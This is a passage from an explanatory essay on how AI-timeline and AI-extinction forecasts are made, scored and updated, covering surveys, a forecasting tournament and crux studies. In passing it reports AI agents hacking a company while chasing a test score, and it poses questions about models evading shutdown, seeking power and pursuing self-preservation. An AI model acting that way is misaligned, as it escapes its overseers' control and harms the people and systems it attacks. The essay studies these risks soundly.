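| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Late 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Grace and colleagues put the shift from 2022 to 2023 at 13 years, which implies a 2022 median of 2060. The forecast date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2098 in 2024.

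Conservation of expected evidence doesn't directly apply to median forecasts, because it concerns probabilities and averages, and a median can drift predictably. Suppose AGI has a constant 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any year. The median is then always about 20 years away, so the median date moves one year later with each year that passes without AGI. Forecasters whose median stays 20 years away may therefore be rational.

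But the passage of time alone can only push a median later, since it removes the earliest dates. The survey medians moved 19 years earlier in eight years, which requires either new evidence or new respondents. There was certainly new evidence, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the median moved most. The complaint must be that researchers should have expected such systems and already allowed for them in their forecasts.

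The surveys can't establish that. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, and one of the three was only a year or two. A large change in a median date may also correspond to a moderate change in belief. Someone whose median was 2061 in 2016 might have given a 30 percent chance of arrival by 2042. If she had raised that chance to 50 percent by 2024, her median would have moved 19 years earlier. In 2016, she could consistently have given up to a 60 percent chance of making that change.

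It is also unclear how much any individual changed her mind. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2022, so wording probably explains little of the biggest shift. But the pool of respondents changed, growing from 738 people in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023, then shrinking to 1,580 in the latest round. About 10 percent of those invited to that round replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less. If people with shorter timelines enter a field, its median forecast moves earlier even though nobody has updated.

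A person can update correctly and still err in the same direction many times in a row. Suppose she thinks a coin is about fair, as firmly as if she had already seen ten heads and ten tails, but it lands heads 80 percent of the time. Her estimate will typically be about 65 percent after 20 flips, 73 after 60 and 77 after 180. Extrapolating this rise seems obvious only in hindsight, because she had no way of knowing which way the coin was biased. If it had been equally biased towards tails, her estimate would have drifted down in the same way.

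*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) found this effect in economics. Professional forecasts of interest rates and growth have been biased for decades, with errors that past revisions seem to predict. In the paper's simulations, Bayesian forecasters who started with reasonable but uncertain beliefs and learned from the same data made the same kinds of errors, which economists have often attributed to irrationality. Quarterly movements in interest rates reveal little about their long-run behaviour, so in one simulation forecasters were still far from the truth after 70 years. The pattern disappeared when their initial beliefs were centred on the truth, and reversed when those beliefs were wrong in the opposite direction.

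Extrapolating the drift might not have helped. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, whose work Farmer and colleagues cite, found that adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its new forecasts worse.

AI timelines probably resemble interest rates in this respect, because a year of new models provides little evidence about how far away AGI is. Forecasters are also all watching the same history. If AI has progressed faster than most of them expected, their forecasts will all have drifted the same way, so a thousand drifting forecasts are hardly more evidence of irrationality than one. The early forecasts could still have been inaccurate, but their errors may have come from forecasters' priors rather than from how they updated.

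Other published dates haven't moved consistently in one direction. Metaculus' medians for its two AGI questions moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. The AI 2027 forecasters have reversed course. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario was published. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model.

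Extrapolating from those two revisions would have given the wrong prediction for the next three. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered the time horizon he considered sufficient. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again. In November, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in "2027 after all". These revisions concern different milestones and partly reflect changes to the model, so they can't be treated as a single belief moving back and forth.

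The November revisions followed METR's report that AI was accelerating development inside Anthropic. thezvi agrees with the direction of the revisions but complains that people should have made many of them months earlier, and asks what they had expected such a report to contain. The size of a revision gives a way to test their answer. Someone who went from 10 percent to 40 percent for superintelligence in 2027 because of the report must have given such a report at most a 25 percent chance beforehand (0.10 / 0.40). If they had thought it 80 percent likely, they should already have been at 32 percent or more (0.80 × 0.40).

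People who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating its progress could honestly pass this test, because confirmation by outsiders would be news to them. It's less clear how much confirmation they got. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, citing trade secrets, so most readers still have to rely on METR's judgment of data they can't see.

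## How well calibrated forecasters are, and what would change their minds

A person can follow every rule for updating her beliefs and still hold probabilities that don't match what happens. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022, is the most elaborate attempt to collect existential risk forecasts that could test for this mismatch.

### The tournament and its first outcomes

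From June to October of that year, 169 specialists and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with rewards both for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament produced the median forecasts mentioned earlier for extinction from AI by 2100, 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

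The groups disagreed less about the near future. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2035. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

By then, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with those answers. Four of the 38 questions were about AI progress, and the table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

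| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups clearly underestimated AI progress, but these four questions can't show that either group was badly calibrated. To judge the superforecasters, we also need to count the events they thought unlikely that did not happen, and the tournament had many of those. The four results are also related, because a forecaster who misjudged the general pace of AI would probably get all four questions wrong.

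The results favour the experts' view of the pace of AI. If the four outcomes were conditionally independent, the experts' probabilities would multiply to 0.2 percent and the superforecasters' to 0.003 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 65. If a single fact about that pace decided all four, only the least expected outcome would count, and the ratio would be 8.6 / 2.3, or 3.7. The true ratio is probably between these two.

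Even this advantage may come more from optimism than from knowledge. Specialists who always expect their field to advance quickly will look well informed whenever it does. Climate specialists also expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters did, and were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50.

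Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

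The most accurate forecasters don't agree about extinction, so everyone else can't simply defer to them. The correlation between short-run accuracy and views on each long-run risk was close to zero, which makes accuracy so far a poor guide to whose estimate of extinction to trust. Skill at short-run forecasting could still be relevant to long-run risk, however, because with at most 169 people a true correlation of 0.15 could easily look like zero, and 38 questions measure each person's skill only roughly.

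More questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, experts gave a 9 percent chance, and superforecasters 1 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts. If he hasn't, it will be only 0.99 / 0.91, or 1.09, in favour of the superforecasters. It would take about 26 independent questions like this one, all resolved no, to cancel one resolved yes. A group that assigns very low probabilities can therefore look slightly better for years and then lose its whole lead after a single yes.

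FRI has since set up its standing panel of AI experts. AGI in 2032 wouldn't refute the panel's 2026 median of 2050, because someone with that median might still give a 20 percent chance to 2032 or earlier. Only the panel's shorter-range forecasts can test its calibration soon. One advantage over the AI Impacts surveys is that FRI designed the panel to be longitudinal. If the same people answer repeatedly, a shift in the median can't come merely from new respondents.

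### Why overestimating rare events barely changes a score

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 percent and another puts it at one in a million. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the forecasters' scores on past questions would not show which one to trust, even if those questions resembled extinction, because overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score.

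The Brier rule scores a forecast by the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, while the logarithmic rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In one hypothetical example, the true probabilities of a set of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always gives the true probability, and Forecaster G does the same, except that he never goes below 1 percent.

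F is the better forecaster, but the two differ on only 1 percent of events, and by less than one percentage point on each. If ε is the lowest probability that G will give, F's average advantage per event is approximately

logarithmic rule: ε²/4 = 0.000025

Brier rule: ε³/3 = 0.00000033

Luck affects scores far more than this. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F and G would each have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, for F to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G.

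Those totals apply when F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, luck affects both scores equally wherever their forecasts agree. Roughly 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either rule, though that is still more than anyone is likely to make.

A better way to catch the error is to look only at forecasts of rare events instead of the total score. Suppose someone gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. If her forecasts were right, about three of the events would happen, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. A few hundred forecasts could therefore reveal the overestimation, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call it "empirically undetectable". The bigger problem is that this check requires hundreds of resolved events that resemble extinction from AI, and there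 are none. Someone could be well calibrated at 1 percent for epidemics and coups and still be wrong by a factor of 10,000 about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upward. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens, so a person with a range of estimates in mind has reason to report a figure near the top of it. For example, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 10 percent gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 3.4 percent, although her middle estimate is 0.1 percent. But the mean is also the number she needs for a decision, as in the earlier example of three uncertain steps to catastrophe, so reporting it isn't really a distortion.

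### Scoring forecasters against each other

Outcomes in 2100 will be known too late to reward forecasters for accuracy, so on long-run questions the tournament rewarded them for predicting each other's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this method, called reciprocal scoring. The organisers choose forecasters with excellent records, divide them at random into two teams, and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. Each team can then learn its score within days, even on a question about the next 25 years.

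The method relies on the two teams having no contact, so that each team's one good clue to the other's answer is the truth both are trying to estimate. Each team should therefore study the question and report its honest best guess. This fails if the teams collude, or if both can guess the same number without doing any work, so the organisers need rules that make those strategies impractical or unattractive.

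Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring a "silver standard". They would trust it only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict things that people can check. They also suggest asking forecasters to predict both an event and other people's forecasts of it, so that researchers can eventually compare the two. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring in some real cases, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies.

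They doubt that this success carries over to AI extinction. It would carry over only if more effort brought forecasters closer to the truth, which requires evidence to study, and if teams had no easier way to predict each other. The tournament itself may have created an easier way by publishing its medians. Suppose the true risk is 5 percent, but everyone remembers the published median of 0.38 percent. Two teams that both answer 0.38 will score perfectly, and a team that works out and reports the correct answer will score worse. In later tournaments, forecasts might converge only because everyone starts from the same published number, and an observer could mistake that for growing knowledge.

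### Asking for the update in advance

Scores can't yet show who is right about extinction, but people can say beforehand which evidence would change their minds. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their probability of an existential catastrophe. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis*, presents the work.

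Half the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other half were AI safety researchers and other specialists who were concerned about the risk. Many of this second group were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online, and met in pairs on video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

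Participants and researchers together produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the 33 most promising into questions, nearly all with a deadline in 2030, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Four questions received more careful treatment, about an hour each. For every question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen, using the rule that a participant's current probability of catastrophe must equal the average of the probabilities with and without the event, weighted by how likely each case is.

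Take someone who gives a catastrophe 20 percent. She thinks a certain event has a 35 percent chance of happening, and she would go to 28 percent if it did. If it doesn't happen, she must go to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7 percent. To measure how much the answer would tell her, the researchers used a quantity that amounts to the expected fall in her uncertainty. With uncertainty defined as

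H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

the value of the question is

H(0.20) − [0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157)]

which is about 2 percent of H(0.20). A value of 100 percent would mean that the answer told her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

By this measure, 2 percent is a good crux. For the question each participant picked as most informative, the median value was about 5 percent in the concerned group and 10 percent among the sceptics. The table shows four questions that were among the most informative for at least one group, with the probability of catastrophe each group would assign after each answer. It also includes a question about a sudden fall in the computation AI needs, which is not very informative for either group but would narrow the gap between them more than most questions would. All the figures are group medians, so the numbers in a row need not average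 out as one person's must.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
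| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The computation needed for leading performance in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 32% / 23% | 2% | 0.3% / 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This may be reasonable, since a shift among people whose judgment you trust suggests they have seen something new. But the question doesn't identify what evidence would persuade those people, and members of a group who all wait for each other may never change their minds.

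The median member of either group would not have changed their forecast in response to several events that commentators often treat as important. These included American economic growth averaging 4 percent a year to 2030, mandatory testing of AI systems before release, and four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing instrumental goals such as self-preservation. Some participants thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce to mean much.

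### The best crux, and how little it would settle

The question about replication and shutdown did the most to bring the two sides closer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake, a sceptic who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and Yael, a concerned forecaster who puts it at 22.9 percent. Blake would move to 0.22 percent if evaluators found these abilities and 0.196 percent if they did not. Yael would move to 30.5 or 19.4 percent. Neither treats the finding as strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, Yael's forecasts imply that it is about 1.5 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, and Blake's imply 1.1 times.

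A positive finding would push the two further apart, to a difference of about 30.3 points. A negative one would bring them to 19.2 points. Combining their forecasts gives a positive finding a 22 percent chance, so the expected difference is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

compared with 22.7 at the start. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent.) Most of the expected agreement comes from years in which evaluators find nothing and concerned people relax a little. The two sides don't meet in the middle.

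Concerned participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer than they had believed, while others thought it would be reassuring because it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. One sceptic thought that models might have the abilities in only a very weak form, and that the discovery would lead people to strengthen safeguards. Like Anna and Ben, these people interpreted the same event differently because they had different scenarios in mind.

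The deadline for this question is 31 December 2030. The attack on Hugging Face would not settle it alone, because a positive answer requires evaluators to conclude that models have all three abilities, and the outside investigation examined how agents broke into a company while pursuing a test score. We therefore can't infer from the participants' stated updates how they ought to react to the attack. This is a general weakness of cruxes, because people commit to an update on one precisely worded event, and then a different event happens that is only somewhat like it.

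Stated updates may also be unstable. The project asked about AI killing people in two incidents of increasing size, using a ten-minute and a one-hour version of the question. The median concerned participant would have raised their probability of catastrophe to 37 percent in the short version but lowered it to 17 percent in the long one. Differences in wording may explain part of this, and each group had only 11 members. Still, likelihoods are a weak basis for updating if their direction changes when people think for longer.

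### Why two months of argument changed so little

The median probability of an existential catastrophe fell from 25 to 20 percent in the concerned group and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics. The sceptics contributed little to the concerned group's decline. Six people in that group lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because of how governments and the public responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

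Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the lack of convergence, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics had included the corresponding argument about extinction, that it requires many things to go wrong, on their own list. The omitted argument may matter most, because people who disagree about which outcome needs the long chain of events will start from very different priors.

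Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much either, because each crux would change so little. Several surprises together could matter more than any one alone, but the researchers did not ask how participants would react to such a combination.

The groups differ much more about the long run. Both expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40 and 30 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or collapse well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute is therefore about what happens between the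 arrival of very capable AI and the loss of human control, and how long that takes.

A difference in how people treat arguments underlies this. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, others have often gone extinct. One commenter on the summary suggested that the concerned group has to rely on theory because it predicts a break with history, while sceptics can point to the historical record.

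Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if an argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. Their failure to be moved is some evidence against the argument, but how much depends on how likely they would be to change their minds if the argument were sound. Superforecasters have earned their records mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, where predicting little change is usually right, and in the tournament they were less likely than the experts to predict the AI progress that followed. They may be good judges of most arguments but still be hard to persuade with long arguments about the future.

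### Better questions

Better cruxes may exist, and FRI has also tested a method for finding them. For its *Conditional Trees* study, researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each for plausible events that would greatly change their probability of extinction from AI, and then for further events that would matter if the first ones happened. The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters then rated.

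The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the new ones were on average nine times as informative about extinction. The table lists the four most informative questions of each kind, again measured by the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove.

| Question | Source | Average value |
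|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause deaths on a large scale, followed by an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive part of a country's population of basic rights or access? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning generate? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to try to disable an AI that seeks power? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Does an effort to align superhuman AI succeed? | Platforms | 0.28% |
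| Does AI pass a demanding version of the Turing test? | Platforms | 0.27% |
| A question about brain emulation, the simulation of a brain in software | Platforms | 0.23% |
| Does AI reach parity with human intelligence? | Platforms | 0.14% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions for their own interest and not as clues to extinction, but it gives some indication of the news that people treat as evidence. Nearly half of the popular questions concerned faster AI progress and only 7 percent concerned harm from AI, compared with 36 and 20 percent of the questions from the interviews. These superforecasters would barely change their estimate of the risk if they learned that AI had matched human intelligence on a test. A person who raises her probability of catastrophe with every new benchmark record is assuming a connection between test results and risk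 that they reject.

The second question in the table has unusually concrete criteria. It would resolve as yes if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze assets affecting at least 1 percent of its population for over a year. These precise criteria make the answer easy to agree on but also make the event unlikely, and a near miss counts as a no.

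The fourth question is less clear-cut. It has a deadline of 2050 and includes hacking among its examples of power-seeking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did hack, so the answer may already depend on whether stopping them counts as an attempt to disable the AI, and on whether people accept that agents trying to get a high test score were seeking power.

All of these values come from eight people making quick conditional forecasts about very unlikely events. Experts also seemed more interested in questions about whether alignment had succeeded. The experts were highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of already being worried.

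### An evening at Harvard

People without a settled view change their minds more easily. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk on the book at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him that lasted about 35 minutes, and Soares took questions from the audience afterward. Kestin and Soares surveyed the attendees before and after the event.

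About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median probability for extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, and the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four chose the same band both times, 29 moved up, and six moved down. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and nobody moved down, with an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

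Before the talk, 93 percent of this audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls. We can therefore learn little from the results about how a sceptical audience would respond.

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward movement. It compares the hypothesis that each of the 35 people who changed their answers had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up, which is the proportion observed, with the hypothesis that each was equally likely to move up or down. The first hypothesis fits so well partly because the researchers took its number from the data. Someone who had considered every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand would get a ratio of about 590. That is still strong evidence that answers tended to rise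 during the evening, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Whether the attendees updated correctly is harder to judge. They knew from the book's title what Soares would argue, and anyone who expected to find him convincing should have started with a higher probability. But they may not have known how strong his case would be. Because they all heard the same talk, the 29 upward updates are closer to one surprise than to 29 independent ones, and they don't prove that people failed to anticipate their own reactions.

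People who gave higher estimates afterwards also tended to be more confident in them, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they really updated their beliefs. A persuasive but mistaken argument would produce the same pattern, and a wish to agree with the speaker might too, although the survey was anonymous. A third survey some months later would help separate these explanations, because answers influenced mainly by the setting should move back toward people's earlier estimates.
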